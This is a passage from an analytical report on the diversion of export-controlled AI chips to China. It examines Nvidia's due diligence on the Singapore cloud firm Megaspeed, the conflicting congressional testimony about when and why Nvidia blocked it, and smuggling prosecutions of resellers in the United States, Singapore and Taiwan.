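Nvidia did not build most of these machines. Cotton's letter, which relies on a New York Times investigation, describes a "complicated routing" of chips through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions. Selling to the subsidiary was not necessarily unlawful, by the same reasoning Supermicro applied to its Fiberhome joint venture. But a Singapore start-up with a Chinese former parent, buying American chips through a Chinese server maker's subsidiary, warranted a slow, thorough review.

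| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7Road creates Megaspeed in Singapore | Press reports |
| 2024 | Megaspeed commits to $2 billion of purchases | Press reports |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation | Government statement |
| Late 2024 | A US authority asks Nvidia for records on Megaspeed | Teter's testimony |
| May 2025 | BIS asks Nvidia for a broad set of sales records | Government statement |
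| June 2025 | US and Singaporean officials carry out an end-use check | Government statement |
| June or October 2025 | Nvidia blocks sales to Megaspeed | Disputed |
| August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed | Megaspeed |
| October 2025 | The New York Times publishes its investigation | Public record |
| December 2025 | Singapore police confirm that they are investigating | Police statement |
| 11 November 2026 | Jensen Huang resigns, and returns eleven days later | Public record |
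| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed to the Entity List | Public record |
| 1 to 3 December 2026 | Huang and Teter testify | Transcripts |
| 8 December 2026 | Prosecutors unseal charges against Shuwei Shao | Indictment |

Shao, the fourth defendant in the Supermicro case, allegedly paid for servers that he was secretly ordering for Megaspeed and others. The charges against him are the closest US prosecutors have come to publicly accusing Megaspeed.

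### What Nvidia checked

Nvidia gave its fullest public account of its checks in October 2025, in answer to the Times. The article, reposted by World Trade Scanner as *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, quotes a spokesman who said the compliance team had found that a company headquartered outside China owned and ran Megaspeed, and that there were no Chinese shareholders. He said Nvidia staff had also visited Megaspeed's sites several times, most recently that week, and "found no evidence of diversion". He described the business as "a small commercial cloud" of a kind that US export rules allowed.

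Nvidia was right to check ownership first, because sales to Megaspeed would have needed a licence if its ultimate parent was in China. Nvidia may have reached the right conclusion despite Megaspeed's origin, because 7Road could have sold the unit, and Cotton's letter calls it a spin-off. But a seller that knows its customer was recently a Chinese firm's foreign branch needs to find out who bought it, with whose money, and whether the old parent kept any influence. A list of shareholders provides only part of this information and would not reveal a backer like Shao, if the allegations against him are true.

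"Small" is an odd way to describe Megaspeed. At $35,000 a chip, its 2024 commitment alone would have bought about 57,000 chips, enough to fill a data centre of about 70 megawatts. The spokesman may have meant only the equipment that was switched on when the staff visited. If so, the visit left open the more important question of where the rest was.

Others had already found signs that much of the hardware was idle. According to Cotton's letter, the Times investigation described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and a Malaysian data centre where US officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes. Those facts resemble several red flags that BIS published in May 2025. They also have innocent explanations, since a young cloud company may have few staff and data centres often open late. A supplier with access to the site could have asked for the power contract and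 the construction schedule.

Nvidia knew by then that Southeast Asian customers were a problem. Fortune (2025) reported that in late 2024 Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to audit customers in the region and confirm that those customers still had their servers. At about the same time, a US authority was asking Nvidia for records on Megaspeed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Teter did not identify the authority. He also described a post-shipment review that examined whether Megaspeed's hardware had reached the customer and destination named in the sales paperwork.

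Nvidia checked ownership, visited the sites and reviewed past shipments, which is more than many sellers do. It is less clear what findings would have worried it. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips fill about six servers, which together are worth over $1.5 million. In an inventory of more than 100,000 chips, a gap of that size could be a counting error, and it would be unreasonable to assume a crime. But export law has no allowance for small losses, and a smuggler testing whether a supplier is paying attention would sensibly start with a small number. A good compliance programme would at least record the gap and require an explanation.

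The committee's Republican majority reports that Chinese companies wanted Nvidia to sell them licensed H200 chips through two intermediaries that press reports had linked to smuggling. Asked about those reports in the interview, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion inside China mattered. It matters under the EAR because a licence covers a named end user, so a licence to supply Alibaba does not permit the chip to end up with a military institute.

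### Two dates and two reasons for the block

All accounts agree that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025 without a government order, but they differ on the month and suggest different reasons.

| Account | Date of the block | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce and Justice Departments, 16 November 2026 | June 2025 | No reason given, but it follows the May records request |
| Nvidia spokesman, November 2026 | June 2025 | A voluntary decision |
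| Teter, 2 December 2026 | October 2025 | Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff open crates in Malaysia |
| Huang, 3 December 2026 | Gave no firm date for learning of it | Megaspeed would not let Nvidia look in some boxes |

According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang. The timing suggests that Nvidia was reacting to the investigation, although the departments do not claim that.

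Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), which analyses the 183-page transcript, reports that Teter told the House he made the decision to cut off Megaspeed. He was "certain" the cut-off happened in October, but unsure whether anything had happened earlier. He recalled that he made the decision after a site check in Malaysia, where Megaspeed told Nvidia's staff they could not open the crates. Huang gave senators the same reason a day later. However, The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026) dates the cut-off to June.

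The two reasons are compatible. It makes sense to inspect a customer's equipment after a records request from BIS, and to stop supplying the customer if it refuses to open a crate. A sealed crate is very weak evidence of what is inside, as the Supermicro indictment suggests in alleging that the defendants showed inspectors stand-in equipment. If Teter's memory of the sequence is right, he followed the "Know Your Customer" guidance by dropping the customer after finding a red flag he could not resolve.

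The dates are harder to reconcile. Nvidia's trade staff might have put a hold on the account in June, and Teter might then have ordered a permanent block in October that also covered Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix. Alternatively, one of the dates may be wrong. Nvidia could resolve this by publishing the entry from its sales system, which should show when the block began.

If the block came in October, Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed for about four months after US agents had visited it and stopped in the same month that the Times published its findings, so the block looks less like vigilance. If it came in June, Nvidia's October statement to the Times is awkward, because it publicly vouched for a customer that the company had refused to supply since the summer. Nvidia's spokesman may have had legal reasons for not mentioning the block, and "no evidence of diversion" could have been literally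 true, but the statement would still have given readers a more favourable view of Megaspeed than Nvidia apparently held.

### Hardware that kept arriving

Megaspeed reportedly imported another $787 million of goods after the block. At the average price of its earlier purchases, that would buy about 22,000 chips, although some of the money may have paid for networking and other equipment.

There is no public evidence that Nvidia shipped these goods directly, and it probably did not. Nvidia's spokesman said the block prohibited "any further sales or shipments" by the company. But server makers build and sell most of the machines that contain Nvidia's chips, and Teter indicated to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia may not have told them about the block. A server maker that did not know about the block could have kept filling Megaspeed's orders with chips it already had or with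 new chips it ordered for its general business.

Other explanations are possible. Some of the goods may have been in transit when the block began, and resellers may have supplied others. If the $787 million count starts in June and the block started in October, part of the total is not evidence of a leak, because Nvidia had not yet closed the account.

Still, a supplier that does not share its block list stops only the sales that it makes or knows about. Nvidia may have worried about telling other companies that it suspected a customer of smuggling when its evidence was some unopened crates. It could have avoided most of that risk by telling server makers, without giving a reason, that it would not support or supply chips for orders from Megaspeed. Few server makers would have argued, because chips were scarce.

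The block also did not initially cover other companies in Alice Huang's network. Teter said that Nvidia had stopped selling to them since November, which seems to mean November 2026, after the affair had become a public scandal. It is not known whether any of them bought chips between the two blocks. A careful compliance team would have checked companies with the same directors or owners when it blocked Megaspeed in 2025, because a blocked buyer's easiest next step is to order under another name.

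The Entity List has none of these gaps in law, though it can have them in practice. Since 23 November 2026, the licence requirement for Megaspeed has applied to server makers and resellers as well as to Nvidia. The listing followed the end-use check by about 17 months.

### Who was responsible

Huang told the House committees that Tim Teter had ultimate responsibility for export compliance at Nvidia. When lawmakers put this to Teter the next day, he said that trade compliance staff answered to him but that he did not run the whole function, which he called "a team and companywide effort". When Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, suggested that no single individual had been in charge, Teter replied, "I think that's right," according to Sharpe Research.

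Later in his interview, Huang also divided the job among Teter, the finance chief, and the operations teams, so the two men disagree less than they first seemed to. Compliance should in one sense be everyone's job, because a salesperson will often see the first warning. But BIS puts management commitment first among its eight elements, and an assessor who asked Nvidia which executive was responsible for the programme would have got two different names or none. Supermicro had a related problem in 2024, when one man was both finance chief and compliance chief.

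Nvidia did have an advantage over Supermicro in that someone could stop a sale, even if nobody was formally in charge of deciding when to. Prosecutors describe holds at Supermicro that never ended the sales. When Teter decided to block one of Nvidia's largest foreign customers, the block took effect, at least for Nvidia's own sales. Teter recalled recommending the block to Huang, who went along with it.

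The chief executive's knowledge of the customer was thin, at least by December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists what he said he did not know or could not recall:

- how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, and for how much;
- what due diligence Nvidia had done on the company or on Alice Huang;
- whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries;
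- why Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) describes Huang as "largely evasive". The head of a company as large as Nvidia cannot be expected to remember an ordinary customer's due diligence file, and a witness under oath has good reason not to guess. But Megaspeed was the biggest buyer in a region US officials had been watching for years, and Huang had 27 days to prepare.

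Huang and Teter also disagree about when Huang learned of the block. Teter says he told Huang "right away". Huang told the House that he did not know until "quite a bit later", as Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) reports, and he told the Senate that he learned the reason only between the two hearings. Sharpe Research points out that Teter never says outright that he gave Huang the reason, and that Teter acknowledged he had sometimes wrongly assumed Huang knew things. After more than a year, the two men may honestly remember events differently. A short written notice to the chief executive when the block began would have removed the doubt.

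Much of the early reporting on the interviews relied on lawmakers' statements about them. Sharpe Research compared 32 of these statements with Teter's transcript and judged 12 correct and 14 right in part or in substance. It found none plainly false, but 3 were not in the transcript and 3 could not be checked. The statements were reasonably accurate overall, but Teter's own words are the better source where both are available.

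### The chief executive and the customer

Huang resigned in November 2026 partly because of an undisclosed personal relationship with Alice Huang. He told senators that it began in late 2024 and ended in late 2025 or early 2026. If those dates are right, it overlapped with the May 2025 records request, the end-use check and the block, whichever date for the block is correct, but began too late to explain why Nvidia first accepted Megaspeed as a customer. However, he also told the House that he and Alice Huang had been in occasional contact since late 2023.

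The main compliance concern is whether the people at Nvidia who assessed Megaspeed could judge it freely. Megaspeed's head was close to Huang, their own chief executive, and Teter, who oversaw them, believes that Huang withheld information from him. A company normally handles such a conflict by having the executive disclose it and stay out of every decision about the customer. Nvidia could not do this because it did not know about the relationship.

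A 2025 episode shows how the conflict could affect Nvidia's compliance function. Teter learned by email that Huang and two senior Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss the Singapore government's investigation. He understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". Within days he had probably spoken to both Alice Huang and the lawyer. He then raised what he called a "strange issue" with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who referred him to the agency's enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation.

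A careful supplier might make the same call, since it has good reason to ask regulators whether it should keep shipping to a large customer under investigation. But Nvidia made this call after meeting with the customer about the customer's difficulties, and its chief executive had a private interest in the answer. When lawmakers asked Teter whether Huang had wanted the call made as a favour to Alice Huang, he said one "must consider the possibility".

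Nobody has shown that the relationship changed a decision about a sale. Teter said that Huang accepted the block without resisting, and BIS gave away nothing. US officials have reportedly concluded that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies, and nobody has reported any charge against her. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said it had not investigated her for espionage. It gave her a stern warning over possibly inaccurate declarations but found insufficient evidence of an offence. The Compliance Podcast Network also cautions that the public sources do not establish espionage or any effect of the relationship on export policy.

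The visible harm is to confidence in Nvidia's checks. When its spokesman said in October 2025 that the company had examined Megaspeed and found nothing wrong, neither the public nor, apparently, Nvidia's own general counsel knew about the relationship. A finding that clears a customer is less credible if the head of the company has a reason to want it. In early December Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission that senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". The company was describing weaknesses in its financial-reporting controls, but it is hard to believe that the tone on export compliance was any better.

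### Nvidia's defence and Megaspeed's

Huang wrote in his prepared statement to the House that Nvidia had complied with all export laws and had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it believed was sending them on to China or planning to. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. In *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, Gioino (2026) calls this a defence built on what Nvidia knew. Two days later, Huang repeated the main point to the Senate and promised to "get to the bottom of" the affair (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

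The statement about Megaspeed carries little weight because the witness could not recall what his company had done to check. The broader claim is more serious, but under the EAR a seller need not believe that diversion is happening, only be aware that it is highly probable. In 2024 Nvidia had a new customer with a Chinese past and an enormous order, which was only a reason to ask questions. From May 2025 it also knew that BIS wanted to see its Megaspeed records, and from the day of the crates it knew that the customer was hiding something from it. Nvidia says it stopped selling in response. Its legal exposure, if any, probably lies in whatever it sold between the first records request and the block, so the difference between June and October matters.

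Nvidia's spokesman also pointed out that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and that Nvidia had received no "is informed" letter about it. This is a good defense against the charge that Nvidia defied the government but a weaker one against the charge of poor diligence, because companies must follow up on red flags even without a letter, and customer due diligence is meant to find suspicious buyers who are not yet on any list.

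The argument about distant customers is weakest here, because Nvidia had approved Megaspeed, inspected its buildings and told a newspaper who owned it. Nvidia probably could not see Megaspeed's cloud tenants or anyone who might have acquired servers from it. But it could have asked Megaspeed for a list of its main tenants and made further sales conditional on getting one.

Cherney reported for Reuters in December 2025 that the chips had gone to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Before the remote-access rule of November 2026, BIS did not expressly control such rentals, and Nvidia's spokesman was relying on this when he called Megaspeed's business lawful. With 136,000 chips of the H200's class, Megaspeed would have had nearly 180 times the computing power at which the new rule requires a licence for Chinese tenants. The alleged diversion is a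 separate legal matter because it involves servers that physically went to China.

Huang did change his position on whether AI chips had been diverted. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Meeks says that Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. According to the committee's majority, Huang answered more cautiously, saying he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. He declined to say whether he stood by his 2025 statement.

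Megaspeed told reporters in 2025 that it operated "fully in compliance with all applicable laws", including US export controls, and has also said it cooperated with the authorities. Thairath Online reports that Megaspeed referred further inquiries to Nvidia and that Malaysia, where most of the company's data centres are, was monitoring its compliance. The claim of cooperation is consistent with the events of June 2025, when US and Singaporean officials entered Megaspeed's premises and questioned its head. It fits less well with Teter's account of crates that Nvidia's staff could not open, although a customer may refuse its supplier an inspection for commercial reasons and still cooperate with the police.

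### What the government told Nvidia

Lawmakers from both parties have criticised Nvidia, though not always for the same thing. The Republican chairmen of the two House committees, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, accused Huang of "willful blindness to his role in our national security" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). They seem to have used the phrase more loosely than it is used in export law, to mean that he had not taken an interest in Chinese espionage or in military uses of his chips. After Teter's interview, they made a criticism closer to the export rules, questioning whether Nvidia had "maintained basic export control compliance systems" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026).

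Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, directed part of her criticism at the administration. In her opening statement, reproduced in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), she said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that". Meeks asked why officials had not told Nvidia about their concerns. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had already blamed Lutnick, a fellow cabinet member, for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

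Their complaint has substance. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and its agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025. BIS could have sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter at any point, which would have removed any doubt about what Nvidia knew. It could have sent the same letter to the server makers, which were probably shipping most of the machines. According to Nvidia, BIS sent no letter. The listing came only in November 2026, a week after the departments publicly defended their handling of the case.

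Investigators have reasons to stay silent. A letter to a supplier may reach the suspect within days, especially if the supplier's executives are friendly with the suspect, and a suspect who is still buying may lead agents to whoever receives the goods next. Officials may also have lacked the evidence for a defensible listing. But these reasons were stronger in early 2025 than later. By the end of June, Megaspeed knew about the investigation because agents had questioned its head, and Nvidia knew because it had been asked for its records. Secrecy therefore seems to have had little purpose left when $787 million of hardware was on its way.

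The departments respond that their work on Megaspeed was excellent and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. They also cite 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Those charges are from other cases and do not explain the long gap in the Megaspeed case.

Nvidia's role in drafting policy complicates the relationship further. Teter told the House that in early 2026 Kessler gave him proposed national security conditions for selling H200 chips to China. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies, combined their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call between US agencies. Regulators often consult industry, and conditions that no buyer can meet are useless. But BIS was relying on advice from a company that would profit from the sales, while another part of the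 government was investigating where one of that company's largest customers had sent its chips.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Supermicro, and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS has issued since January 2025. Lutnick is due to testify to the committee on 17 December, according to EconoTimes. The list should show whether BIS warned any of the server makers about Megaspeed, even if it never warned Nvidia. If BIS did warn them, the server makers will find the $787 million much harder to explain.

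## Resellers and brokers prosecuted in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan

Supermicro and Nvidia both had compliance staff who could hold an order or visit a customer. Prosecutors have also brought cases against much smaller firms, some of which were little more than one owner and an address. Such a firm may have no export compliance programme beyond signing the forms its suppliers ask for. If the owner lies on those forms, only the supplier's own checks can stop the sale.

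### A dormant company in Texas

Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, founded Hao Global in November 2014, but the company was then inactive for almost ten years. According to Covering Katy News, Hsu began using it to buy AI chips in October 2024, with a vacant office suite as its address. He agreed to buy 3,160 of Nvidia's H200 chips and 3,872 of the earlier H100s. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) gives the total price as $160,815,000, or about $23,000 a chip. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said the company "had virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, 2025).

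Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025. The pleas became public two months later, when prosecutors announced an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and agreed to cooperate. The court set his sentencing for February 2026. Ganjei called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case.

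Hao Global agreed to buy $160 million worth of chips, a figure headlines often give as the value of the chips smuggled. It paid only about $53 million, according to Covering Katy News, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's affidavit against another defendant, puts the purchases at $60 million or more. On any of these figures, Hao Global received well under half of what it ordered.

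The Wire China used court documents to identify the seller as Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. It found no indication in those documents that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

Hao Global's first purchase, in October 2024, was 60 baseboards for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that holds up to eight AI chips and goes inside a server. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A logistics company collected the goods from Lenovo's distribution centre and flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

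The next order was about five times as large. In January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global sent Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards worth $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user, which was also false. BIS agents stopped the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta on 24 February.

### What Lenovo could have checked

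| What Lenovo could see | An ordinary check | What it would probably have found |
|---|---|---|
| A new customer with a $10.8 million order | Ask for accounts and trade references | Ten years without any business |
| An office address in a Houston suburb | Visit it or ask for the lease | A vacant suite |
| An end user in the United States | Contact the end user independently | No genuine order |
| An AI company in Thailand | Contact the company and its data centre | No genuine order |
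| A small firm committing to $55.6 million | Ask where the money comes from | A logistics company in Hong Kong |

None of these checks needs an investigator. A bank would make most of them before lending Hao Global a small fraction of the money.

The type of goods gave Lenovo another reason to question the order. A baseboard only runs inside a server with ordinary processors, a power supply and cooling. Companies that buy 60 baseboards normally build servers, and Hao Global did not. Lenovo could have asked who would assemble the machines, which a real end user would have been able to answer.

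Hao Global would have passed one of the tests that BIS later recommended. Guidance that BIS published on 13 May 2025 tells sellers to check whether a customer was incorporated after October 2022, when the chip controls began, and Hao Global dated from 2014. A dormant company can therefore look more established and safer than it is. A related red flag, that the customer received no advanced chips before the controls, would have applied to Hao Global, but it also applies to most honest buyers. Hsu had placed these orders before the guidance was published, so Lenovo had only the older "Know Your Customer" guidance to follow.

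Lenovo told The Wire China that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Hsu's plea supports the claim about false paperwork. He had acknowledged in writing that the products could not leave the United States without a licence. This acknowledgement helped to show that he knew the rule, but it did not keep the chips in the country.

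"Domestic" describes the first order better than the second. Once Hsu named a Thai end user, Lenovo knew that the chips were supposed to go abroad, even though the buyer was a Texas company. Exports to Thailand did not require a licence at the time, so the sale could have been lawful if the Thai company had been real. But Lenovo had the same reason as any exporter to check whether the company was real. The $160 million was less than 1 per cent of what Lenovo's infrastructure business made in 2025, which may explain why nobody senior looked closely.

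According to Fox's affidavit, the Houston company arranged another collection of chips from the seller's distribution centre on 14 March 2025, 18 days after agents stopped the shipment in Atlanta. Fox does not name either company, but his description matches Hao Global and Lenovo. If Lenovo knew about the Atlanta shipment, it had a strong reason to release nothing more. It may not have known, because agents often keep an investigation quiet, or the agents may have wanted the deliveries to continue so that they could follow them. Lenovo says it "fully cooperated with federal authorities" but does not say when that cooperation began.

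### Questions that came too late

Prosecutors charged two other men in Operation Gatekeeper, and both have pleaded not guilty. Fanyue Gong owned a New York firm that provided IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses. He allegedly organised workers in warehouses around New York to disguise Nvidia chips before export. Benlin Yuan was an executive at the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company. He allegedly sent employees to inspect a batch of disguised chips for Fortune Global, without knowing that BIS already controlled the warehouse.

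After BIS detained that batch, Yuan and others allegedly prepared false information for the agency, which Fox calls "a compliance back-story". The affidavit also quotes a message in which Yuan asks how Fortune Global is related to the goods and writes that the reply should be "based on the facts". His lawyers could use those words in his defence. But his company should have asked who owned the goods and where they were going before it sent anyone to inspect them.

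Papers that agents found in a New Jersey warehouse show how little a delivery address can prove. An invoice named an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200 chips and Australia as the destination. Two shipping documents showed that a Massachusetts retailer of Nvidia products had sent goods to the warehouse. A seller could have discovered that the address was a logistics company's warehouse, but exporters routinely send goods to such warehouses before a flight, so this alone was not very suspicious. Calling the Australian company would have been more useful. The papers do not show what either seller knew.

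The logistics company that ran the warehouse could see more than any seller could. Its orders gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents, which was unusual. Its representative had seen Nvidia's name on the goods and taken photographs, which agents later received. After a tip about the pallets, agents found $30 million worth of chips and servers in the warehouse. In this case, the tip was more effective than any end-user certificate had been.

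### The Californian reseller

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in City of Industry, near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced an indictment charging him with conspiring to break the export rules, smuggling goods out of the country and conspiring to launder money. Each conspiracy count carries up to 20 years in prison and the smuggling count up to 10. Hsu has admitted his scheme, but the charges against Lui are still allegations.

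Earthmade's line of business was more suitable than Hao Global's. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, found a wide range of Supermicro-based servers on its website, along with one Dell server and several Nvidia products. Kovar saw the website in October 2026, not at the time of the sales, and prosecutors have not said who made the servers in the case. When Kovar's publication called Earthmade, it reached a recorded message from a man who gave his name as "Greg". Many honest small businesses have similar voicemail messages, but few handle $300 million worth of AI servers.

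According to *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), prosecutors allege that Lui and others bought the servers through Earthmade in 2023 and 2024. They allegedly gave US manufacturers documents that named permitted end users in countries where the sale needed no licence. The servers went to places such as Malaysia and Singapore and then to China. IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) also reports that Lui allegedly knew the true end users were Chinese. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government.

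The best-documented transaction is an order for 27 servers worth about $7.6 million, which Lui allegedly placed in January 2024. The servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur with a packing list that indicated the chips inside could not go to China without a licence. In March an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that a buyer in China now had the servers.

If the manufacturer had asked in March 2024 to see the 27 servers running at the declared site, it would have learned that they were not there, assuming that email was true. Earthmade kept receiving money from Malaysia until October, so an early check might have prevented later sales. The request would have been reasonable even though the guidance recommending site visits did not come until May 2025, because the manufacturer was selling restricted chips through a small reseller to a customer it did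 not deal with.

The manufacturer could also have checked the declared site's power supply before shipping. The 27 servers cost about $281,000 each, close to the usual price for a machine with eight advanced chips. Servers of that kind would probably need roughly 270 kilowatts in total before cooling. At the same price, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers, which would need over 10 megawatts. But the indictment refers to more than one manufacturer, so perhaps no single manufacturer received orders of that size.

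The payments might also have exposed the scheme, though mainly to Earthmade's bank. Two companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. IANS and Kovar both describe them as shipping companies. If that is right, the money came from firms that would normally move servers, not use them. Earthmade paid the manufacturers itself, so they could not see where the money came from unless they asked. Before filling a reseller's multimillion-dollar order, a supplier can ask for the end user's purchase contract and proof that the end user is the one paying.

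### New, dormant and unsuitable resellers

Other US cases involve similar firms. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) describes ALX Solutions, founded shortly after the chip controls began. Prosecutors found at least 20 shipments from ALX to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but none of those companies paid ALX. The US Department of Justice says agents also found messages on the two defendants' phones about sending chips through Malaysia to evade US law.

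A supplier would have seen that ALX was new and could have asked who its customers were. But it could not have seen who was paying ALX, so only ALX's bank and investigators had access to the strongest evidence against the company.

In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people in Florida, Alabama and California. The US Department of Justice alleges that they used a front company called Janford Realtor, which never did any real estate business. One defendant owned a technology distributor that, according to Fortune (2025), the indictment describes as licensed to sell Nvidia chips. If the allegations are true, the scheme included a seller who should have questioned why a real estate company wanted AI chips.

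Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that many smugglers seem to be opportunists. Some may run a genuine trading company and then discover how profitable it is to resell AI chips. This weakens any check that relies on a firm's history. Hao Global had no business and ALX was new, but Earthmade apparently made its money selling servers, and the distributor had a licence from Nvidia. A supplier that rejected only new or unsuitable resellers would have turned away some of these firms and might have approved the rest.

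Checking the end user is more useful, because a smuggler can find a respectable reseller more easily than a respectable company willing to say it will use chips it will never receive. Hao Global and Earthmade both allegedly relied on false statements about the end user, and Hsu has admitted making his. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that he claimed to be reselling to customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand.

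Such a check seems to have worked in at least one case. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged a Chinese citizen and two Americans with conspiring to smuggle AI chips. The chip maker could not verify that their supposed end user in Thailand was genuine, and the order did not go through. Nvidia told The Daily Signal that the case showed its "due diligence process works well". This is only one case, and the company had every reason to publicise it. Hsu also named an end user in Thailand, but the seller in his case released at least 32 baseboards.

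A seller that refuses a buyer protects only itself, because the buyer can try a reseller that asks fewer questions. Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had made "several efforts". If the seller also reports the attempt to BIS, the agency can warn others.

### Singapore's fraud charges

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Dell and Supermicro supplied the servers, and prosecutors later told the court that the case involved transactions worth about $390 million. According to the charges, two Singaporeans conspired in 2024 to falsely assure a supplier that the servers would go only to the authorised end users. The third man, a Chinese citizen, allegedly told a supplier in 2023 that the end user would be a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

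Singapore has its own controls on strategic goods, but its government says it has no obligation to enforce export restrictions that another country imposes alone. The charges therefore accuse the men of lying to a supplier, not of breaking the EAR. Such a lie is an offence under Singapore's Penal Code whatever it is about, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. In Hsu's case, by contrast, the crime was sending chips abroad without a US licence, and the lies were the means of doing so.

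The Singapore prosecutors can win their case without showing that any server reached China, if they prove that the statements about the end user were false and dishonest. A conviction would therefore not prove that the servers went there. K. Shanmugam, then the minister for law and home affairs, said in March 2025 that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and that officials did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. A US prosecutor would find it hard to bring a diversion case without evidence of where the goods ended up.

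A false statement signed by a customer is therefore even more useful to prosecutors in Singapore than in the United States. Prosecutors there would have had much less to charge if the suppliers had never asked who would use the servers. More specific questions also make lies easier to prove, because the name of an end user and the address of its data centre are easier to check than a general promise to comply with export law.

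Fraud law treats the supplier as the victim, which can make it look more careful than it was. The charges concern whether the buyers lied, so the court has little reason to examine whether Dell or Supermicro should have detected the lies. Before shipping, either company could have looked up the named end user in Singapore's public company register and asked it for evidence of a data centre. A supplier that filed the buyer's statement without reading it was negligent, even if the buyer had committed fraud.

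### Taiwan's indictment

Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 in an AI-server diversion case. The defendants reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees. The case is separate from the New York charges against Supermicro's co-founder. The indictment does not establish guilt or show that either company knew of its employees' alleged conduct.

Taiwan, like Singapore, applies its own law. Its Foreign Trade Act requires permits to export "strategic high-tech commodities," and exporting them without one is illegal whether or not the United States also objects. The government also keeps its own list of restricted foreign buyers, to which it added Huawei in 2025. Taiwan's Criminal Code separately punishes forging documents or knowingly making false entries in business records.

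Until a server leaves Taiwan, officials there can also inspect it and question the people who sold it, which US agents cannot do without their help.

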